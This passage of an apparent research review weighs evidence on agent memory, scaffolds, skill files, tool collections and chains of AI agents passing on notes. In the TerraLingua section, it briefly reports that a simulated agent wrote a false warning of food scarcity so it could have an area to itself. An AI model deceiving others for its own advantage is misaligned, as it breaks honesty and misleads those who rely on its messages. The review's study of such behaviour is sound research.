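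Even when it met 89% of the constraints, Sonnet 4.6 completed no group trips, because every traveller's plan had to be right. A somewhat better model or memory might suddenly start completing trips, even though the share of constraints met could rise by at most 11 points.

### When taking notes gets in the way

Memory can also make an agent worse. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. The tasks would take a person anywhere from less than five minutes to more than two hours, and partial solutions earned partial credit. Each model tried each task three times in an ordinary agent loop and three times in the same loop with a scratchpad. The agent could add a note by making a tool call, and the harness put all its notes into the prompt on every later turn.

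On tasks of more than half an hour, no model did better with the scratchpad. Kimi K2.5's score fell from 0.85 to 0.71, Mistral 24B's fell from 0.71 to 0.58, and two other models lost 0.08 and 0.06. Khanal and colleagues label six models harmed and four neutral, but three models had the same loss of 0.03, and they label two of these harmed and one neutral. A fairer summary is four clear losses and six small or negligible changes.

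The researchers blame the overhead. Every note uses one of a limited number of steps, and the growing scratchpad takes up room in each prompt. For example, 1,000 tokens of notes re-sent over 40 turns add 40,000 input tokens, a third of the 120,000 that the harness allowed per attempt. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by relaxing the limits.

The scratchpad also could add little information, because the ordinary loop already kept the conversation in the prompt. The notes mostly repeated that conversation, and each attempt began with an empty scratchpad. The study is therefore good evidence against giving agents a scratchpad by default, but much weaker evidence about memory that lasts from one session to the next.

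### Notes that the agent organizes itself

Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?*, gave the agent more control. Their system, SoMem, keeps every original message unchanged and lets the agent write pages of notes about them in Markdown, a plain-text format. A page about someone's work history might record a job at one company from May and a move to another in August, and link each statement to the message that supports it. As new messages arrive, the agent can rewrite, split or regroup pages. Ordinary code rejects any edit that breaks a link and builds a timeline from the pages it accepts.

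Fu and colleagues tested SoMem with questions about long chat histories. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna wrote the notes and answered the questions. The scores below are percentages.

| Test | Whole history | Best other memory system | SoMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 84.2 | 86.3 | 89.0 |
| LongMemEval-S | 65.8 | 74.5 | 76.5 |
| BEAM-100K | 50.9 | 50.5 | 54.0 |

In these tests, models answered better from organized notes than from the whole history, perhaps partly because many questions depend on a few facts scattered through a long conversation. SoMem could also search and read several times before answering, while the model with the whole history answered directly, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. Answering questions is also easier than acting on the answers. He et al. point out that agents with nearly perfect scores on LoCoMo do poorly on MemoryArena's linked tasks.

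The original messages contributed more to the LoCoMo score than the agent's own pages did. The score fell by 8.6 points when Fu and colleagues hid the originals and by 2.9 when they hid the pages. Summaries help an agent find the right place, but they lose details, as compaction does.

The notes also worked for models that had not written them. Fu and colleagues had three models each write a set of notes and four models read every set, and all 12 combinations scored between 90% and 93% on LoCoMo. An organization could therefore switch to a new model without losing its accumulated notes. Changing the model could still raise scores more than adding SoMem did. On LongMemEval-S, SoMem scored 90.2% with DeepSeek V4 Flash, almost 14 points more than with GPT-6 Luna, while GPT-6 Luna gained 11 points from using SoMem instead of the whole history.

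### Does more experience keep helping?

Notes would produce a rate change only if their benefit kept growing as they accumulated. The six-purchase shopping tasks show little sign of this. Waseem and colleagues found no reliable benefit at the first purchase, when agents had stored nothing from the task. Mem0 raised the average score by about 10 points at the second, fourth and sixth purchases. Hindsight raised it by 14 points at the second and fourth but only 3 at the sixth. However, six purchases are too few to reveal a long-term trend, and they differ in how much they depend on earlier ones.

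*Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* (2026) varied the amount of experience directly. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, answered 37.8% of questions correctly with no stored experience. Its accuracy rose to a peak of 52.4% as the number of practice tasks it could learn from increased to 1,000. The researchers saw no plateau, but a busy agent would handle many more tasks than that.

*Design Space for Scaling Continuous Memory in Multimodal Computer-Use Agents* (2025) covers a wider range. Its agents operate websites and retrieve the ten most relevant examples from a bank of past attempts, each stored as a compact set of numbers that the model takes in directly instead of text. On Google Maps tasks, the success rate rose from 31.7% with 500 stored attempts to 53.7% with 10,000. ReasoningBank's text lessons, drawn from the same attempts, produced less than half the improvement.

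A twentyfold increase is a little over four doublings, so each doubling added about five points on average. Suppose every doubling has the same effect and an agent adds 500 attempts a day. The first doubling, from 500 to 1,000, takes one day, but the one from 10,000 to 20,000 takes 20 days. Progress would slow down, whereas the historical argument predicts that it would speed up. To keep a steady pace, a company would have to keep doubling the number of attempts its agents share.

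The same gains could still amount to the other two kinds of jump. A company that replaced its agents' bank of 500 attempts with a ready-made bank of 10,000 would get all 22 points at once, which is a level jump. An employer who needed an agent to succeed more than half the time would see a threshold effect. If each doubling of the bank added the same number of points, the agent would become useful to that employer at about 6,000 attempts.

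Storing more records can also lower performance, at least temporarily. In *Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning* (2026), success rose from 44.4% with no stored records to 46.8% with 20, fell to 43.2% with 30, and reached 48.0% with 50. The agent retrieved only two records at a time, and with 30 stored it sometimes missed the best ones. Changing the number it retrieved brought the score back to 46.8%. *Remember Me, Refine Me* (2025) found that retrieving records beyond a certain number can also hurt performance by bringing in misleading ones.

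Errors are a more serious threat, because an agent that imitates its past attempts can repeat a mistake and then store the result as a new example. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found this in a driving agent. Each method of adding records did worse than the same method did when the researchers made sure every record was correct. When they put errors into the agent's starting memory, its performance dropped rapidly within 500 runs, even though it stored nothing new.

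*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a general law for agents whose model weights are fixed. Under this law, performance depends on the agent's experience, its storage capacity, and the computation it can spend on reading and writing memory. When one of these runs short, adding more of the others stops helping. This is still a hypothesis, but if it is right, a better memory system would raise performance only until the agent reached the next limit. A better model could also move those limits, because it would already know more, so it would need to store less, and it could draw more from the same notes.

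## Comparisons of whole scaffolds across many models

Memory is only one part of a scaffold, which also includes the agent's tools, instructions and skill files, and any ability to hand subtasks to helper agents. To measure the combined effect of these parts, researchers run the same model in several complete scaffolds. The results seem to conflict. In one analysis, the right scaffold cut costs about a hundredfold, while in other tests heavily engineered commercial scaffolds did no better than a simple loop.

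### Gains measured in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that developers apply to a model after its main training, such as tools, prompts and scaffolds. Ten points on a mathematics test may mean more or less than ten points on a programming test, so they converted each improvement into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG):

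$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Here $C$ is the compute used to train the model, and $C'$ is the compute needed to train a model that performs equally well without the technique.

One of the scaffolds Davidson and colleagues assessed is LATS, in which a model writes several candidate programs, tests them, reflects on the failures and continues from the most promising ones. On a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 when GPT-4 had only a few solved examples in its prompt. They estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much computation to train as GPT-3.5, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training computation. If developers quadrupled training computation every year (a rate chosen only for illustration), a tenfold increase would take about 20 months. However, LATS used roughly 80 times as much computation per problem.

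Davidson and colleagues also converted an early form of external memory, a database of text passages that a model searched while predicting the next word. After a little extra training to use the database, the model showed a gain of 43 on one dataset but close to nothing on two others. Most of the techniques had gains above 5. They took the underlying results from other papers and had little confidence in any single figure.

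In 2023, researchers often compared a scaffold with a model that answered directly and had no tools. Today even a plain scaffold lets the model run commands and react to the results, and developers train models to work that way. Most comparisons from 2026 compare one working scaffold with another, so they don't measure the gain from having a scaffold at all.

### Eighteen models on one leaderboard

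In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues built a shared system for testing agents and recording what each run costs. They began with 21,730 runs, covering nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. In *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?* (2026), Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used the leaderboard's data on 18 models. They mostly compared scaffolds designed for a particular benchmark with the leaderboard's generalist scaffold, in which the model does everything by writing Python code.

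In the strongest cases, a specialist scaffold reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so switching to such a scaffold would be worth about two years of that progress. That would be a level jump in cost rather than in what agents can do.

They also asked whether models or scaffolds explain more of the differences in accuracy between agents of similar cost. They used a regression, which estimates how much each factor contributes to a result:

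$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{constant} + b\,\ln(\text{cost}) + \text{benchmark} + (\text{model or scaffold})$$

The left side of the equation is the accuracy $p$, transformed to stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, so that a rise from 94% to 95% counts almost five times as much as one from 50% to 51%. With only cost and benchmark included, the equation accounted for about 52% of the variation. Adding a number for each scaffold improved the fit more than separately adding a number for each model.

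That comparison is hard to interpret because most scaffolds in the data appear on only one benchmark, including eight of the ten in the original list by Kapoor and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues included the benchmarks from the start so that a scaffold would not get credit for an easy benchmark. But the overlap still favours scaffolds, which could appear to matter more than models even if both mattered equally. If one specialist scaffold helps a lot on a science benchmark and another does harm on a web benchmark, the regression captures both effects because each scaffold has its own number. A model that is unusually good at science and unusually bad at browsing gets a single number for both, and the rest of its pattern counts as unexplained.

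The regression may also understate the effect of model choice because it controls for cost. Stronger models tend to be more expensive, so holding cost constant probably removes part of their advantage. Kapoor and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.1 at 150 times the price of Gemini 2.0 Flash per input token.

A study without this overlap reached the opposite conclusion. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), Bandel and colleagues tested five agent designs with five models on six benchmarks, without tailoring the designs to each benchmark. Among the closed models, the choice of model explained more of the variation in overall performance than the choice of design did.

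The leaderboard gives better evidence that the best scaffold depends on the model. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and reading files, switching to a specialist scaffold made some models cheaper and more accurate but made others worse. A model that beat another in the original scaffold had only a 58% chance of beating it in the specialist one. But on a benchmark of scientific data analysis, a scaffold that has the model debug its own code helped every model.

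### Commercial scaffolds against simple loops

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, tracks their time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR normally uses two general-purpose scaffolds of its own for these measurements. It had a practical reason to compare them with commercial scaffolds, because if the commercial ones were much better, its measurements would understate what agents can do.

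In February 2026, METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex. It compared Claude Code with ReAct, which is little more than the basic agent loop, and Codex with Triframe, in which one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals.

METR used bootstrap samples to judge whether the differences could be due to chance. A bootstrap sample simulates rerunning an experiment by drawing from its results at random, putting each one back after it is drawn, until the new set is as large as the original. Some results appear more than once and others not at all. If one scaffold has the longer time horizon in nearly every sample, its lead doesn't depend on lucky results on a few tasks.

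Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would produce. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe was probably slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. These percentages measure confidence about which scaffold is better, not the size of the difference. METR concluded that the choice of scaffold made no huge difference for either model.

METR also raised Claude Code's limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens to see if it needed a larger budget, but the time horizon barely changed. A more likely handicap is that both commercial scaffolds are meant mostly for people who check on the agent as it works. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a task by offering to do more, although no user was there to reply.

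*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), a workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), also examines cost. It tests two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks.

| | Goose | OpenHands-SDK | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48% | 50% | 50% |
| Tasks completed, MiniMax M2.5 | 38% | 46% | 46% |
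| Tokens per completed task, Qwen 3.6 Plus | 28,000 | 841,000 | 1,148,000 |
| Tokens per completed task, MiniMax M2.5 | 37,000 | 843,000 | 1,547,000 |

For the same model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 points, while OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens as Goose. (The paper's breakdown of failures has slightly different totals, which imply a largest gap of 10 points.)

The fortyfold figure is probably too high. Goose's total works out to roughly 750 tokens per turn with Qwen, which looks too low to include all the instructions and growing history that a scaffold normally resends on every turn. Goose also reports tokens differently from the other two scaffolds. Vats and Golev mention accounting as one possible cause of the gap, but they still consider the ratio sound.

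### Comparing a new scaffold with a rerun

Agents can behave differently from run to run, so two scaffolds can get different scores by chance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured this variation by rerunning the same models in the same scaffolds. They tested seven models on real software bugs in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold with a single command-line tool and no compaction.

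On the 45 hardest tasks, rerunning the same model in the same scaffold typically changed the result on 13% of tasks. Switching scaffolds also changed the result on 13%, and switching models changed it on 26%. Averaged over the seven models, the three scaffolds scored within 1.5 points of one another. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model, fixed 36 or 37 of the 45 bugs in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

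Liu and Han found larger effects for particular pairs of model and scaffold. On a bigger set of 445 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, probably because of a small design decision. When the model's reply hit the length limit, Claude Code asked it to continue, but OpenCode did not and lost 33 attempts as a result. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks, but by less than 2 points on the larger set.

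Costs varied more, but far less than in the other studies. The most expensive scaffold cost 8% more per attempt than the cheapest with Opus 5.5, and three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. Yet mini-SWE-agent cost slightly more with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because the model took more steps and the scaffold never shortened the history.

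Liu and Han also tested how much a year of scaffold development had added. Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code came within one task of its result in the current version. They cite another study in which 35 successive releases of one scaffold did not significantly improve a fixed model's results, while token use nearly doubled. These are the most direct tests of whether better scaffolds alone keep raising capability, and neither shows a steady rise. But 45 tasks are too few to detect small gains, and fixing one bug doesn't require an agent to remember earlier sessions.

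### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Compared with | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues, on LATS | A model with examples in its prompt | Equivalent to over 10 times the training compute | About 80 times higher |
| Gundlach and colleagues | One generalist scaffold | Higher with most specialist scaffolds | Up to 100 times lower at equal accuracy |
| METR | Two general-purpose scaffolds | No clear difference | Not compared |
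| Vats and Golev | Other open-source scaffolds | 0 to 8 points apart | Up to 40 times apart |
| Liu and Han | Other production scaffolds and reruns | Usually within 5 points, at most 14 | From 3% to 4 times apart |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the baseline. Claude Code did exceptionally well in the analysis by Gundlach and colleagues, which compared it with the generalist scaffold and one built for reproducing scientific papers, but it had no clear advantage over METR's simple loop. Gundlach and colleagues point out that many of their scaffolds would have looked far better against an agent without tools. A scaffold that is poorly connected to the benchmark also makes a very weak baseline. In a study that Liu and Han describe, one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

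The effect of a scaffold also depends on the task. Most coding tasks need little more than a way to read files, edit them and run tests, which every scaffold compared here provides. GAIA depends more on how an agent searches the web. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds and found that Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of the harder questions correctly in ReAct but 84% in a scaffold with separate planning, acting and reviewing roles. This 28-point gap is twice the largest in Liu and Han's coding study.

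Starace's ReAct scaffold had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool, so some of the gap may come from the tools. But results also differed between the other two scaffolds, which had identical tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 86% of the harder questions when it wrote a plan and then carried it out, compared with 75% in the scaffold with three roles.

Budgets can create or hide differences between scaffolds. LATS beat a larger model partly by using much more computation per problem, and OpenCode failed tasks with one model because of a limit on reply length. Without a budget limit, a study may find similar accuracy at very different costs, as Vats and Golev did. Using more tokens doesn't reliably improve results. Vats and Golev cite a public benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 57.8% in one scaffold and 52.1% in another, with a 65-fold difference in input tokens. According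 to Liu and Han, the lower-scoring scaffold used more.

The findings are therefore compatible. An agent can improve a great deal at once when it gets its first adequate scaffold. After that, switching to another general-purpose scaffold usually changes the cost more than the success rate, unless the new scaffold supplies something the task needs and the old one lacked.

### Skill files and larger tool collections

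A general-purpose scaffold may lack specialist knowledge. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 tasks from eight fields, with and without skill files that experts had chosen. The files explained how to handle a type of problem but did not give the answer to the specific task. With the files, the average success rate across 18 combinations of model and scaffold rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved.

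Success rates on some tasks changed almost completely, rising from zero to 81.5% on one intrusion-detection task. The average gain was 28.8 points in natural science and 11.6 in software engineering, where models already know most of the procedures. The overall average is probably higher than it would be for ordinary work, because Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which the files made no measurable difference.

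Gains were smallest for tasks with the most skill files. Tasks with one file improved by 18.0 points, those with two or three by 19.0, and those with four or more by 10.1. These groups contain different tasks, so the number of files may not fully explain the difference. Length also seemed to matter. Tasks with compact or standard-length files gained about 20 points, while those with comprehensive documentation gained 0.7.

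Li and colleagues had three agents write skill files and then attempt the tasks using only those files. Success fell 8 to 12 points below the level without any files. Some agents never found the files they had written, and some files contained errors presented as fact. These agents had no experience to record when they wrote the files, whereas Voyager saved a program only after it had worked. The result is evidence against asking a model to write down what it already knows, but it does not show whether agents can build useful skills from completed work.

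To isolate the effect of a larger tool collection, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks the same in *ToolBottleneckBench*. They tested 21 combinations of model and settings on simulated office tasks. The necessary tools were always available, and the researchers added similar tools that were useless for the task. Going from 8 tools to 128 lowered success by 17.5 points when the agent saw the full list throughout, and by 12.3 points when the list shrank to the relevant tools after the agent first used one of them.

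Most of the second loss came from a limit on reply length. Given a long list of tools, some models wrote so much that the scaffold cut them off. Making the limit 16 times as high reduced the loss in the six worst-affected combinations from 43.7 points to 2.7. The scores of the eight combinations that never hit the limit changed by less than 3 points. A long list of tools can therefore hurt performance in a scaffold with tight limits even when the model itself can handle it.

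Adding potentially useful tools doesn't guarantee steady gains either. In *EarthVerse* (2026), an agent for Earth science scored 9.8 points lower with 170 tools than with six general ones, though the decline in score was uneven, and it used 19% more tokens. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) found that growing a library from 100 to 500 tools did not reliably improve scientific problem-solving, because searches began to return tools that resembled the right one. In *Eta Given Delta* (2026), an agent that diagnosed software faults did noticeably worse without its tool for reading logs, but removing two less relevant tools made no significant difference.

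Training can reverse the pattern. *TimeART* (2026) compared an 8-billion-parameter model that had not been trained to use time-series analysis tools with one that had. As the number of tools rose from 5 to 21, the untrained model's accuracy fell from 43.5% to 40.3%, while the trained model's rose at every step, from 48.5% to 57.1%. A large collection of tools can thus help a new model a lot even if it did little for the previous one. If the tools already exist, performance might rise abruptly when a model that can use them arrives.

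### Do stronger models gain more?

Before running his experiment, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. The table shows the difference between each model's best and worst scaffold, leaving out runs affected by a software fault.

| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
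| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 points | 6 points |

Across the three Claude models, from weakest to strongest, the prediction held for the easier questions but failed for the harder ones. GPT-5.5 depended little on its scaffold at either level. Opus may have needed no help with the easier questions but been capable enough to benefit from better tools or structure on the harder ones. Starace switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money, so the gaps might differ in normal use.

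The strongest models seem to gain somewhat less from skill files. Li and colleagues tested 15 models in the same scaffold, OpenHands. The next table groups their published results by how well each model did without skill files.

| Models | Average success without skill files | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Five weakest | 22% | 16 points |
| Five in the middle | 32% | 19 points |
| Five strongest | 43% | 12 points |

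The average for the weakest group is low because of one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which gained only 4 points. The other four gained 19 on average. GPT-5.5, which scored highest without skill files, still gained almost 16 points, so a high starting score doesn't rule out a large improvement.

A scaffold may also lose its advantage when a larger model learns to do without it. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes experiments in which student models were trained to match a scaffolded teacher without using the scaffold. Students the same size as the teacher fell short, but students that were larger or reasoned at greater length narrowed or closed the gap. The paper also proves, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that a scaffold carrying out a search can solve problems that a model limited to short reasoning cannot.

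Stronger models can also design scaffolds for weaker ones. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini averaged 48.8% accuracy when it answered directly. With the best scaffold that another model had built for it, it outscored the larger GPT-5.4, which had no scaffold, on all four benchmarks. The gains were greatest where the builder could turn the reasoning into fixed code, while a scaffold based on human design did better on some of the other tasks. A new model could therefore suddenly improve cheaper agents already in use without changing their weights.

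## Chains and groups of agents that pass on written knowledge

Most scaffold comparisons start agents afresh on every task, so they can't test whether knowledge builds up as one agent hands its work to the next. Psychologists use transmission chains to study this in people. Each person in the chain learns from the one before and passes on what they learned. Researchers have begun to run the same kind of experiment with AI agents.

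### Eight people with two lives each

Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, had ten chains of eight people play ten simple video games without explaining the rules. In one game, the player has to pick up a key and reach a door while avoiding monsters. Each person had two lives per game and then left a written message for the next player, who could edit it before passing it on. Players could earn a bonus based on their own results and the next player's.

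The first players completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later generation completed about 1.5 more on average. Tessler and colleagues compared the chains with people from an earlier study who had played alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the chains got as far as the solo players in roughly the same number of lives, so eight strangers sharing sixteen lives seem to have learned about as much as one person using all sixteen.

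The messages grew from a median of two sentences to six. They also protected the chains from weak players. Sometimes a person failed the first level of a game that the previous player had finished, but the text was still passed on, and the next player could finish the game.

Written messages thus let knowledge outlast the person who gained it, with little loss. But the chains gained knowledge no faster than one person who never had to stop, and later generations added fewer new statements about how the games worked. Each game had only four to six levels, so there was also less left to discover over time.

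### One agent with eight lives, or eight agents with one

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, adapted this design to AI agents, using 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In each life, the agent reads a screen, sends some actions and sees what changes. The life ends when the agent reaches the goal, runs out of moves or breaks certain rules. A row of five marks shows its progress, and the fifth mark is the goal. The layout changes with each life but the rules stay the same, so knowledge of a rule remains useful while a remembered route does not.

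In one world, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials, in a code of off, dim, bright and blinking. Pressing the first button gives the agent a mark and starts a countdown of three moves. The agent must press the second button before the countdown ends, and before pressing it must have set the dials as the lamps show and made one extra move. If it fails, everything stops. To win, it has to succeed four times.

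The agent has to work all of this out. In its first life it might press the first button, gain a mark, try a dial and find that the game has ended. It can write down that the button earns a mark and that the game ends soon afterwards, but it has seen too few lamp settings to know what the lamps mean. The next agent sees other lamp settings but can't compare them with the earlier ones. An agent that remembers several lives can compare them and notice that two of the lamps always match the dial settings that work.

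Liu compared a chain of eight agents, each playing one life, with a single agent that played eight lives and kept its whole history. Each agent in the chain inherited only a note of at most 300 characters, or about 50 words. A note of that length can state all the rules of a world, since Liu also prepared one for each world that did. The table gives average marks out of five, taken over the last four lives for the chain and the single agent.

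| Model | Told nothing | Chain with notes | One agent with its history | Told the rules | Share of the gain lost in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 19% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 30% |
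| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 39% |

The last column compares the chain's shortfall with everything the single agent gained from its history. All six models did worse as a chain than as a single agent. For four of them, the chain took eight generations to reach the level the single agent reached after about four lives. The GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek chains reached only the level of the single agent after 2.5 and 3 lives, respectively. The chains were still improving in the last life, so their learning was slow but had not stalled.

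Tessler's human chains did not have this handicap, but the two experiments differ too much to show that people are better at passing on knowledge. The human players played the same levels as their predecessors, had two lives instead of one, and wrote longer messages. Nobody has yet run human chains on Liu's worlds.

### Summaries of summaries

Each handoff in Liu's chain changes three things at once: a new agent takes over, it receives a 300-character note instead of the full history, and the note's writer has seen only the previous note and one life. Liu separated these effects with two more kinds of chain. In one, each new agent received the complete record of earlier lives. In the other, agents still played from a 300-character note, but its writer could first read the complete record. The next table divides up the loss, in marks, on the ten worlds where each model had lost the most.

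| Cause of the loss | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing each note from the previous note | 1.82 | 1.08 | 0.81 |
| Cutting the full record to 300 characters | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Changing the agent | −0.05 | −0.49 | 0.30 |
| Total | 2.59 | 1.31 | 2.03 |

Changing the agent hurt performance little or not at all. Astra even did better when a fresh agent read the record than when the original agent continued. For the two stronger models, Sol and Astra, most of the loss came from summarizing earlier summaries. Letting the writer read the full record recovered 70% of the loss for Sol and 82% for Astra. It recovered only 40% for Terra, because Terra was also worse at summarizing the full record.

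The figures of 70% and 82% are probably somewhat too high. Liu picked these worlds because the chains had done badly in them, and part of that was presumably bad luck that new chains would not repeat. Across all 56 worlds, where this problem doesn't arise, writing from the full record still recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks Sol lost, or 61%.

Longer notes helped too. On its ten worst worlds, Sol's chain scored 1.65 with 300 characters and 3.83 with 1,500. The second score was slightly higher than the score with a short note written from the full record. Liu suggests that a longer note has room for observations that the writer can't yet explain. Telling the writer to revise the inherited note, or to list what it had confirmed and ruled out, made little difference.

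Compaction in many harnesses works like Liu's ordinary chain, with each new summary written from the last one. A harness could instead keep the raw log on disk and have the model reread it before each new summary. In a similar result for a single agent, Fu and colleagues found that hiding the original messages hurt its answers more than hiding its notes about them. On long projects, though, rereading the whole log takes more and more compute, and eventually the log no longer fits in the context window.

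### The edge of a model's ability

How much a chain loses depends on how hard the world is for the model. If an agent can work out the rules in one life, its note only has to state them. If it can't work them out even with its full history, there is nothing to lose. The loss is greatest in between, where an agent needs to combine evidence from several lives.

Sol's chain lost only 0.03 marks in the 13 worlds that its single agent solved within two lives, 0.62 in the 20 that the single agent solved in its third or fourth life, and 1.01 in the 23 that it solved later or never. Astra's losses in the corresponding groups were 0.09, 0.65 and 0.56, with the largest in the middle group.

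Sol's losses keep rising into the hardest group, so the drop in losses at the far end is easier to see by comparing models. In the machine worlds, an agent has to see an indicator in several settings before it can tell what it means. Sol lost 2.23 marks there, but the four weaker models lost only 0.2 to 0.7 because they scored less than 2 even with their full history. The weaker models lost most in worlds about tools, care and trade. The two strongest models lost at most 0.22 marks in the care and trade worlds, which were easy for them.

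Liu concludes that a stronger model moves the loss to harder worlds instead of removing it. Astra lost a smaller share than any other model on this fixed set of worlds, but there was no harder set to test whether its losses would grow again. Still, people tend to give stronger models harder work, so deployed agents may keep losing knowledge at handoffs even as the models improve.

### Perfect copies and partial understanding

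The equations of cultural evolution predict that knowledge accumulates when little of it is lost at each transmission. Liu's data allow a rough check, because a separate model graded every note against a list of the five to eight facts that make up its world's rules. When one of Sol's notes had a fact right, the next note also had it right 89% of the time. A missing fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time.

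Suppose these rates apply equally to every fact, and ignore the few that the notes get wrong. The share of facts in the notes then stops growing when gains equal losses:

$$\frac{0.14}{0.14 + 0.11} = 56\%$$

Sol's notes rose from 30% of the facts after the first life to 50% by the fifth, and stayed there. With perfect copying and the same rate of new facts, they would have reached about 76% by the eighth life. Doubling the rate of new facts, with the same copying losses, would have brought them to about 70%. Copying fidelity matters in these chains, consistent with the theory, but so does how often a writer works out new facts.

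Digital agents, unlike oral cultures, can pass on a complete record of everything their predecessors saw and did. In Liu's experiment, a newcomer could use that record as well as the agent that had produced it. But the record did not give the agents complete knowledge. Agents that knew the rules scored about half a mark more than Astra and Sol did with their full history, and 1.6 to 2.7 marks more than the four weaker models did. Those four lost at most 0.67 marks by handing over notes, so their main problem was understanding what they had seen, which better storage would not have solved.

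### Societies of agents that write

In a chain, each agent passes its notes to the next. In a larger population, many agents can write for one another, and their texts can become elaborate without making the agents better at their tasks.

*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world in which agents must find food, can reproduce, and live for at most 100 steps. They can leave written notes on the ground for other agents to read, change or destroy. Each run started with 20 agents, all running the same open 32-billion-parameter model, and lasted 3,000 steps unless the population died out first. Other models then rated how original the notes were and traced which notes built on earlier ones.

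| Version | Average survival of the population | Notes per agent | Complexity of the texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 steps | 5.3 | 0.68 |
| Agents could write notes but not read them | 2,251 steps | 3.3 | 0.60 |
| Agents received instructions to be creative | 108 steps | 9.6 | 0.73 |

In the standard version, notes built on one another. The longest line of descent averaged 175 links, and in one run a few proposals to cooperate developed into a formal plan for sharing energy. But the complexity score reflects features like vocabulary and sentence structure, not whether a note is useful. The populations with the most complex texts died out soonest, because agents told to be creative neglected food and reproduction.

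Survival is the closest measure of ability in this world, and the populations that could not read one another's notes survived longest. This could be chance, since each version had only five runs and results varied widely. Reading may also have distracted agents from finding food. Some notes clearly helped, such as path markers that other agents later used to find their way. Others were harmful, such as a false warning that food was scarce in the south, which one agent left so that it could have the area to itself.

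In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) gave three agents a shared text store. The agents retained nothing between turns. Letters in the store became garbled with age, and entries vanished after about 16 turns. The only instructions were to be curious and creative, to explore and play, and to continue their work.

In each of ten 100-turn runs, the agents wrote roughly as much text as a novel contains. Some invented names stayed in use for almost a whole run, long after the entries that introduced them had disappeared, because the agents kept rereading and rewriting old text. An oral tradition survives in much the same way. However, the agents had no task that measured their performance, so the lasting names and themes aren't evidence of greater ability. Jones and Hauert also didn't run a version without decay, so they can't say whether decay caused the rewriting.

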